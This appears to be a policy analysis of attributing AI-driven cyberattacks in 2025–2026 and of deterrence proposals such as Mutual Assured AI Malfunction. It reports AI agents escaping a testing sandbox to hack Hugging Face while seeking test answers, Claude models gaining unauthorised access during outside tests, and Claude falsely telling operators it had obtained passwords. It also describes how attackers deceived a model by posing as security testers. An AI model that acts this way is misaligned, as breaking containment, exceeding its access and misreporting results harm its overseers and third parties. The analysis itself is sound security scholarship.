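War games come closer to real decisions because players respond to an opponent and often have to agree with a team. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a game with small actors, in which players played a weak government, a paramilitary group, a company or a network of hackers. Government players tended to use cyberattacks against opponents at home, and opposition groups leaked the government's secrets to blackmail it. In a related survey experiment with 800 people, respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, though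 this seemed to depend on the kind of government involved.

Sukin and Hedgecock cite a game at the US Naval War College in which experienced officers held back from some cyber options because they feared retaliation.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), the largest of these studies, used a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. Some teams had a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command network, and some learned that their own network had a weakness. The game tested whether doubt about such technology makes people strike first or hold back. Fear of the weakness did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons early, though it encouraged some to automate their forces or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. The greater danger came from teams that trusted too much in their ability to disable the enemy's network and planned more aggressive attacks on the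 enemy's nuclear forces.

The players had no real cities at stake, so the game cannot show how often a president would take such a gamble. It does suggest that false confidence can be more dangerous than doubt. A restricted AI defender that admits it cannot identify an attacker may therefore be safer than one that names a suspect with more confidence than its track record justifies.

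## Observation: AI-enabled attacks of 2025 and 2026

Real attacks leave evidence that a test network cannot supply, such as the attacker's accounts, payments and mistakes. Investigators' access to this evidence varied greatly across four incidents between September 2025 and October 2026. The public learned the culprit's name within days in one incident, while the victim's government has named nobody in another. Much of the difference depended on who held a record of what the AI had done.

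### What a model's provider can see

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the operation to a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state.

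The victim of an intrusion sees only what reaches its own network. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to Claude, because they had to pass through computers that the company controls or rents. From its records, it worked out that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets, approved the step from exploring a network to breaking into it, and decided what to steal. Anthropic could also see that the same people were behind all 30 or so attacks, which no single victim could have known. It found signs that they had handed their access to other teams for longer-term use, which suggests a large organisation.

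These records show that people authorised the break-ins and are strong evidence of which system acted, but they are weaker evidence of who those people were. The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences, and they could also have lied when they opened their accounts. Anthropic does not explain how it connected them to the Chinese state. It may have good reasons to keep that evidence private, but outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust, as they did when the FBI first blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony.

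Investigators also needed to check the records, because Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained working passwords when it had not. Anyone who believed everything Claude wrote would have overestimated the damage.

Still, the victims' investigators would have had little evidence of who was responsible, because the attackers relied mainly on standard open-source tools, which anyone can download, and wrote little malware of their own that analysts could recognise. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. It published its findings about two months after detecting the campaign.

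### Taiwan: the attackers' own files

In early July 2026, AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for about four days, taking over at least 85 accounts and copying more than 2,500 personnel records. This time the evidence came from the attackers' own files. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Dream recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace". The workspace held about 1,400 files and documented 12 waves of attack, according to *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (SecureWorld, 2026).

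AI agents keep extensive notes so they can continue a task from one session to the next. Claude kept similar notes for the attackers in 2025. These notes are a new kind of evidence, and a careless attacker may leave them where investigators can find them.

Dream's files were enough to reconstruct the attack but not to identify the attacker. The best clue was the language of the attackers' internal messages. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, notes that they were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese that Taiwan uses. Only the messages point to the attacker, since the stolen data helps to identify the victim. They are weak evidence because an AI agent will write its notes in any language its operator asks for. Faking this clue would take much less skill than forging the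 build record in the Olympics attack did.

The *Financial Times* reported that the suspects were Chinese hackers. Dream declined to name the victim, and neither it nor Taiwan confirmed where the attackers came from. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said the attacks had clear characteristics of an "overseas source" but did not mention China, although another Taiwanese agency had publicly counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. The ministry may have lacked proof, or it may have known more than it wanted to say. Both are possible in the model by Edwards and colleagues, in which a victim sometimes does best to keep quiet about an attacker it cannot punish.

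*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) points out that Dream could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. The agents ran on two free software frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, which can work with many models. Investigators therefore did not know which company to ask for records, or whether any company had them.

### Open-weight models and the missing witness

An attacker can avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model on his own computers. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The developer cannot ban an attacker who runs the model himself, or warn his victims.

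Lee, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks with models from Anthropic or OpenAI. He says this is because the Chinese models have open weights and because their developers do not report criminal misuse.

The second reason matters when an attacker uses a Chinese company's online service instead of downloading its model. A company such as DeepSeek may have records of the attacker's requests, but foreign investigators cannot expect to see them. The Chinese government probably could, which is a risk for a Chinese criminal but poses little risk to a hacker who works for the Chinese state.

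According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic discovered that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One request, from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. Users who run a downloaded model avoid exposing their requests in this way.

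Chinese state groups have already adopted such models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese research company TeamT5, state-affiliated groups more than doubled their number of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine tasks and for writing malware. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase AI caused, because the groups might also have hired more people or received new orders.

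In the same findings, TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used, yet it still identified the groups as state-affiliated, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Lee's argument. TeamT5 must have had other evidence, such as the groups' targets or servers. Losing a provider's records therefore does not make a well-known group anonymous. The loss probably matters more when the attacker is new, as many small actors would be, because analysts have no history to compare.

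Attackers may also have to choose between privacy and ability, because using the strongest models usually means going through a company that can monitor them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a test of hacking ability, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from the training data.

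Many attackers do not need the strongest model. The agents in Taiwan succeeded largely by exploiting basic weaknesses, such as predictable passwords. An attacker can also combine models. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026), from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, mentions a campaign, probably linked to China, that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. Such an attacker could give the most revealing tasks to a private model, so that the company hosting the other model sees only harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic caught the attackers of 2025 even though they had split their work into tasks that each looked legitimate, but it could see every task they gave Claude.

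### Stolen accounts

A provider's records can also point to an innocent customer. Businesses connect their software to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. If a hacker steals the key, the hacker's requests appear to come from the customer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking political activist who used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks for a month in the spring of 2026. He switched between the keys so that his requests blended in with those of the real customers. In one attack he copied about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters used another victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

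Using a stolen key is a much easier way to mislead investigators than imitating a state group's techniques, as AI agents tried to do in the laboratory, because the thief does not have to behave like the key's owner. Anthropic recognised the theft in the cases it published, but nobody knows how many it missed. Before retaliating based on a provider's records, a government would have to confirm that the customer was the attacker.

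### Hugging Face: an attack that nobody ordered

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the system was its own. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* explains that agents running two OpenAI models were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. OpenAI discovered the incident separately, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun investigating by the time OpenAI contacted it.

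Of the attackers in the four incidents, only OpenAI came forward. It had records of its agents' work, so it could establish which system had acted and who had deployed it. Without OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face would still have known that an AI had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Until recently, investigators would have taken the use of such flaws as a sign of a skilled and well-funded group. If the agents had broken into a defence ministry during a crisis, officials might have suspected a hostile state, as the Pentagon did in 1998.

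Other developers have had similar accidents. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems during tests run by outside companies. According to CERT-EU, the models mistook these systems for part of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI are well-known companies that depend on their customers' trust. A secret military laboratory whose agents escaped would have much less reason to admit it, and its government might prefer to deny it.

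In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Baldoni writes that investigators must now work out whether someone ordered an AI's harmful behaviour, or whether the AI acted unexpectedly by itself, malfunctioned, or fell under someone else's control. The company that hosts an agent can best answer this, but it also has the most to lose from some of the answers.

In OpenAI's account, nobody ordered the break-in, but that did not settle who was responsible. California sued the company on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation resembles the "should have known" standard that Malik and colleagues propose for commanders, although the law is different.

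A lawsuit is a form of punishment that can deter a company, even though nobody can threaten its AI agents. OpenAI has money, offices and a reputation to lose, so the prospect of damages gives it and its competitors a reason to prevent the next escape. The risk of being sued could also make a company slower to admit that an unexplained attack was its own, because admitting it would help whoever sued.

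### Binance: when the attacker expects to be identified

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the theft, since the other steps needed no AI.

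North Korea had good reason to expect that investigators would identify it. In February 2025 the FBI had taken less than a week to blame the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to trace than most because the payments appear on public ledgers. Fear of attribution was apparently not enough to deter North Korea from targeting Binance.

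North Korea was not deterred because deterrence requires the expected punishment to outweigh the gain. Even certain punishment would have to cost North Korea more than the $6.3 billion it stole, and if its leaders thought the chance of serious punishment was 10%, it would have to cost more than $63 billion. The real gain is smaller, because thieves lose part of what they steal to frozen accounts and money launderers. But other countries had already imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea, and its nuclear weapons make an armed response very dangerous.

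The theft was nearly 80 times as large as the one from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Better attribution would have added little to the threat of punishment against North Korea, so Binance could protect the money only by stopping the theft.

| Incident | Main source of evidence | AI model used | Attacker named | Time until naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Records of the model's provider | Claude | Chinese state-sponsored group, by Anthropic | About two months after detection |
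| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Files the attackers left behind | Unknown | None officially; Chinese hackers suspected | About six weeks until the suspicion became public |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The developer's own investigation | Two OpenAI models | OpenAI, by its own admission | Five days after the victim's disclosure |
| Binance, October 2026 | Investigations by the FBI and Binance | An AI tool belonging to the victim | North Korea, by the FBI | Weeks |

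### Telling small actors from states

Anthropic now considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable sign that a state was behind it, although investigators treated it as such a sign for many years. Between December 2025 and August 2026, it found a lone activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operation all running campaigns against many victims. It argues that each would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. One of the criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

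Google has similarly concluded that criminals and state-sponsored hackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

An invented example shows how this affects an investigation. Suppose that states and small actors carry out equal numbers of attacks, and that 90% of the states' attacks look sophisticated but only 10% of the small actors' do. An investigator who sees a sophisticated attack can be 90% sure that a state did it. If AI makes 60% of the small actors' attacks look sophisticated, the investigator's confidence falls to 60%. A government that retaliates only when it is more than 70% sure would no longer retaliate, even though the states' behaviour stayed the same.

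Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how often small actors reach this level. Shutting down a power grid is also harder than stealing data from many companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. It named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). If that is right, a crippling attack would still have fairly few suspects, even though many actors could now be behind a large data theft.

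After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, or organising AI agents into a working operation, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones more than technical skill does. Orchestration may not remain a useful sign for long, because free software now gives anyone who downloads it much of the structure that the 2025 attackers had to build, according to a later Anthropic report.

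Malware is also becoming less useful as evidence. In the Russian operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's programs and, if so, rewrote the programs until they were no longer detected. Code that changes this often is hard to match with earlier attacks. Anthropic still found the operation consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence, partly because of its targets. These included Ukrainian officials, European defence organisations and makers of drone parts.

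An attack's targets may remain good evidence of who carried it out, because AI does not give attackers new motives. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but will not fundamentally change their goals. A criminal with an excellent AI still wants money, and has little reason to break into a Ukrainian diplomat's mailbox unless someone will pay for the contents.

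It can be hard to tell whether a state is behind an operation even when the investigator knows a lot about the people involved. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in the city of Changsha. They scouted foreign governments' networks, searched security products for unknown flaws, and collected American military documents of the kind that Chinese intelligence would want. Yet two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Anthropic also found that they concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. They might have been working for a contractor or trying to impress one. A foreign ministry that found their scans in its logs would probably have blamed the Chinese state, perhaps correctly.

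Attackers who use AI can still be careless. One of the ShinyHunters criminals left the address of his server and several passwords exposed. Investigators have solved many earlier cases because of mistakes like these, and an attacker who runs more operations has more chances to make them.

### What happened after identification

When Anthropic identified the attackers of 2025, it banned their accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. A ban is closer to denial than to punishment, because it takes away a tool, and the attacker can still open another account, steal an API key or switch to an open-weight model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the 2025 attackers' method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Publicity may have discouraged some attackers, but clearly not enough to stop the method from spreading.

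The American government went further against a Chinese contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two of the group's systems: QScan, a scanner, and QTRouter, a relay that hides the origin of traffic. Lee writes that the group worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group had been active since May 2018, more than eight years before the seizure, and its intrusions in September 2024 reached Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

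This seizure, too, was mainly denial. QScan's scanning machines reported to central domains, so the government could disrupt the whole system by seizing those domains. An attacker who assembles agents from free software and rents new servers for each operation leaves less to seize. The seizure is poor evidence about deterrence because the group's last known operation, a failed scan of an American election system, was in June, two months earlier.

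The European Union took nearly as long to respond. On July 13, 2026, it imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations linked to Russian cyber operations. It also accused a centre of the FSB, Russia's security service, of directing the hacking group Turla. According to CERT-EU, this was when the EU formally blamed Turla for an attack on Austria's foreign ministry in 2019–2020, more than six years earlier. With delays that long, the officials responsible for an attack may well have changed jobs before sanctions arrive.

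Small actors often fared worse than states once they were identified. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the criminal group Scattered Spider to five and a half years in prison each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority, which caused £29 million in losses. Spanish police announced that they had arrested an alleged member of a pro-Russian hacking group. Police working for Germany and the United States arrested the developer of a phishing service in Indonesia. Police could reach these people where they lived, but could not reach the Russian and Chinese officials behind much larger operations, who were in their own countries.

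This partly reverses the usual contrast between states and small actors. In ordinary cybercrime and espionage, a state is easier to locate than an individual, but its hackers are harder to punish. Police can imprison an individual once they identify him, if he lives in a cooperative country. The threat of prison does not deter someone who works from a country that protects him.

British figures suggest that states still carry out these attacks even though they can be identified and retaliated against. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the head of the NCSC said that most nationally significant incidents now came from foreign governments, not criminals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* puts the share for infrastructure at 75%. These are officials' estimates and, like the earlier counts, leave out any attacks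 that deterrence prevented.

Neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government reported that the July attackers had shut anything down, and Lee describes China's campaign against Taiwan as espionage on an industrial scale. Fear of serious retaliation may keep the campaign from escalating to disruption. But spies also need a network to stay up so that they can keep stealing from it.

To show directly that a penalty deterred a group, a study would have to compare the group's activity before and after the penalty and check whether the same people had moved to another group or tool. Rid and Buchanan's account of the Chinese military unit that Mandiant exposed in 2013 comes close to this. A similar comparison for Turla before and after the July sanctions would be more informative than the number of people sanctioned.

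## Policy proposals: deter rival states, keep dangerous AI from small actors

Sanctions imposed six years after an intrusion cannot undo a lead in AI that a rival has gained in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments act before a dangerous AI exists. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

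Their strategy treats states and small actors differently. Rival states can deter each other with threats, which influence what a state intends to do. Terrorists and other "rogue actors" are less predictable, so governments should limit what they can do by keeping them from getting advanced chips, model weights and dangerous AI skills. A third part of the strategy concerns chip factories, drones and other sources of national strength.

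### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a state learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to sabotage the project, because the rival could lose control of the AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and might be able to dominate everybody else. They think a rival that foresees this sabotage has good reason not to try to build superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

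They most want to prevent an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A threatened state could respond in steps:

1. It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
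2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, stealing the model weights or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It attacks the same targets physically.
5. It widens the conflict, perhaps by threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

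Hendrycks and colleagues advise states against fortifying their data centres so heavily that rivals cannot disable them. They want an understanding like the one the superpowers reached in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Building data centres in remote places would keep attacks on them away from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. On this view, an AI that guards a country's largest data centres should not be too good at keeping a rival state out, because a project is more alarming if nobody can disable it.

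### From attribution to observation

Under ordinary deterrence, a state lets a rival own a weapon and threatens to punish its use, but under MAIM the threat applies to building the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this preemption and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

This changes what the threatening state needs to know. The victim of an attack can see the damage and has to find out who caused it, whereas under MAIM a state usually knows who owns the data centre and has to work out what is happening inside. Of the three errors in Baliga and colleagues' model, misidentification mostly disappears, but false alarms and detection failures remain. A state might sabotage a company that was only training a better customer-service model, or it might miss a recursion until superintelligence had arrived.

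Attribution becomes a problem again once someone carries out the sabotage. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may mistake an attack for a bug. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a hidden attack does little diplomatic damage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. They are right at least about deterrence by denial, since a government that expects a project to fail has less reason to fund it, even if it never learns who sabotaged the last one.

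But Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A warning works only if the rival recognises it and knows who sent it, so covert sabotage, though safest for the saboteur, is a poor way to give one. Stuxnet could not have served as a warning, because Iran did not recognise it as an attack. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. If the United States blamed China for a Russian operation, it might retaliate against the wrong country.

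### Why security against terrorists comes before security against superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be secure against well-funded terrorist groups, and against insiders who would release model weights on principle. They call security against the most capable states implausible. Closing every route for espionage could take years. At least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would drive talent abroad. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated, and China might see the effort as the start of a bid for dominance.

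They also think a public release would probably do more harm than a theft by a superpower. A superpower that steals a model can be identified and retaliated against, and it has a great deal to lose in an epidemic. Once somebody publishes the weights, they can't be recalled and anyone can copy them, including people whom no threat would deter.

A restricted AI defender at an AI company would therefore have an easier job keeping out small actors than beating a peer state's AI. The job may still be harder than it sounds, because a state that steals a model can lose it to a thief or leaker of its own, so keeping the model from terrorists depends partly on the rival state's security. Anthropic's cases from 2026 also suggest that the gap between small actors and states is closing, so a company needs better security each year just to keep out small actors.

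### Chips, weights and safeguards

To keep AI from small actors, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip can also estimate its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then switch itself off.

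One proposal for model weights is to limit how many employees have access and vet those who do. Another is an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The last layer covers models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities. An anonymous new account would get a restricted model, while a verified virologist could get fuller access. Restricting users leaves the model's skills intact for defence, so a power company's security team might use a model that is good at finding security flaws without strangers having access to it.

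Hendrycks and colleagues also propose presuming that developers are partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause great harm. Even if nobody can deter the attacker, liability may deter the developer, which has money to lose, like the financiers in Trager and Zagorcheva's argument.

Tracking chips makes it harder for a small group to train a leading model or run thousands of agents, but it does much less against someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs a few copies. Controls on new open-weight releases would need China's help, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical stocks after the Soviet collapse, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. But one of their examples of chip smuggling is a company in Singapore that illegally sends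 chips on to China. It will be harder to persuade a rival state that chip tracking is a shared defence against terrorists if it also holds that state back.

### Red lines that nobody can see

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney's main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that AI development has no comparable trigger. The United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. China could see a data centre from space without knowing how capable the AI inside was, and developers might spread their training over many sites or hide it. Wildeford and Delaney also warn of false-flag attacks made with AI, and of swarms of AI agents that attack with no clear operator. Difficulty identifying the attacker is a stronger objection to punishing a saboteur than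 to threatening to sabotage a known project.

Their argument about credibility is more damaging. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently harmful cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and an American government that knew this could ignore their threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to argue the opposite, that a vague red line can deter. They note that nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have held back for other reasons. And if the threat does protect power grids, it should also discourage China from taking the third step of the proposed response, openly attacking data centres or their power supply.

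### MIRI's seven conditions

The fullest criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI. Abecassis agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but doubts that MAIM meets the usual conditions for deterrence. The replies in the table come from Hendrycks and Khoja.

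| Condition | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | A recursion is the last possible place to draw the line and may happen too fast to stop | Most projections give it months or years |
| The threatening state can monitor the line | Even developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do | Most laboratories have lax security, and inspections can follow |
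| The threatening state can make the line clear | AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly | Vague lines can deter, and talks can make them clearer |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project, not end it | Data centres and chip supplies are fragile |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Open attacks could lead to war | Attitudes will change as governments grasp the danger |
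| The threat outweighs the possible gain | A delay costs little compared with world dominance | A threat can make a project slower and safer without stopping it |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or domestic politics may push leaders to gamble | No state would press on at all costs if it expected a strong response |

The second condition may be circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But MIRI points out that a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a limit it cannot monitor, and it may need the inspections to monitor that limit. It could threaten something unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in, though Abecassis calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. Spying is a better option, because good spies can learn a lot before any inspector arrives. But the measures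 that keep terrorists and leakers out of a laboratory, such as giving fewer people access to the model weights, also make the laboratory harder to spy on.

On the fourth condition, Abecassis notes that engineers track a training run closely and can restart it from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He admits this is a small sample, and the players were not risking real data centres.

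The sixth condition is the hardest to meet. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in or suffers an attack. The threat therefore adds little to the cost of trying. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 100. If sabotage is the only penalty, and s is the probability that it succeeds, the project is worthwhile when

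(1 − s) × 1,000 > 100

The state should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is at least 90% likely to succeed. If sabotage were 80% likely to succeed, the state would still have an expected gain of 200 for an outlay of 100. To deter it with less reliable sabotage, the rival would have to threaten further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that this would turn a fairly stable form of deterrence into a far more dangerous one.

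Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined state. It could steer that state away from a recursion, make it spend money on protection, and show everyone else what the state intends. These benefits are real but smaller than the one originally promised, which was that nobody would dare to try.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that leading AI requires. Both are easier to see than a model's abilities, and a state would have more time to respond. But governments would also delay useful AI, and they would have to act while the danger was still hypothetical.

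### How likely are states to act this way?

A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM and makes much the same point as Pruet and colleagues, that the motive for sabotage is strong only if a small lead could suddenly become a large one, as it might during a recursion. The comment also counts stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap.

Delaney later divided the question into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would fear losing its power. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

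Delaney's estimates also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. That makes a serious confrontation about two-thirds as likely as the outcome that MAIM's supporters want. The estimates are personal judgements, and he notes that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight.

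*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also leans towards doubt. It argues that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

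Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not seek the highest level of security for AI laboratories, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing and disable their work without missiles. Someone who prefers the race should fortify data centres and promise severe retaliation. Both should want research on verification, because it would let governments enforce any agreement they reached.

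### American policy in 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from government, industry and civil society, who put a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks in AI security. When it was published in July, no American office was in charge of extending existing deterrence policy to AI. The government had declared protecting American AI a priority but had not said what it would do to a state that stole or sabotaged a model. Most of the targets also belong to private companies, so it is unclear how far the government would go to defend them.

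Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a short, deliberately vague public statement. Researchers would first work out how to respond, for example with sanctions, to theft, sabotage, attacks on suppliers or pressure on staff. Gekker and colleagues do not consider attribution the main obstacle because, they write, the government usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation. They say it has more trouble proving this in public, so the policy must settle in advance how to act when the accused state denies everything. They also warn that adversaries would learn from a public list of protected AI systems what is worth attacking.

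This is ordinary deterrence by punishment, and it conflicts with MAIM. Gekker and colleagues want to discourage attacks on American AI projects, while Hendrycks and colleagues want such attacks to remain possible. A government could in principle promise to punish attacks on everyday AI services but accept sabotage of a recursion. It would need a line between the two that both countries could see, which MAIM's critics say is missing. It would also have to judge why an attack took place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who simply want to harm a rival.

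Debate in Washington has focused more on denial and competition than on mutual restraint. In August, CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a report proposing that CISA lead the protection of models and data centres. The same month, Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, welcomed a presidential national security memorandum of June 5 and argued for giving defenders access to AI. Tucker (2026), however, reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures.

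On September 22, CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the president had dismissed warnings of doom and put technological dominance over China first. A government that wants dominance is unlikely to leave its best AI projects open to Chinese sabotage, but it might still threaten China's. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that a former national security adviser from the Obama years has called for the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres and to start preparing drills. This is one person's proposal, not official policy, but if Chinese planners took it seriously, they would have a reason to bury their data centres.

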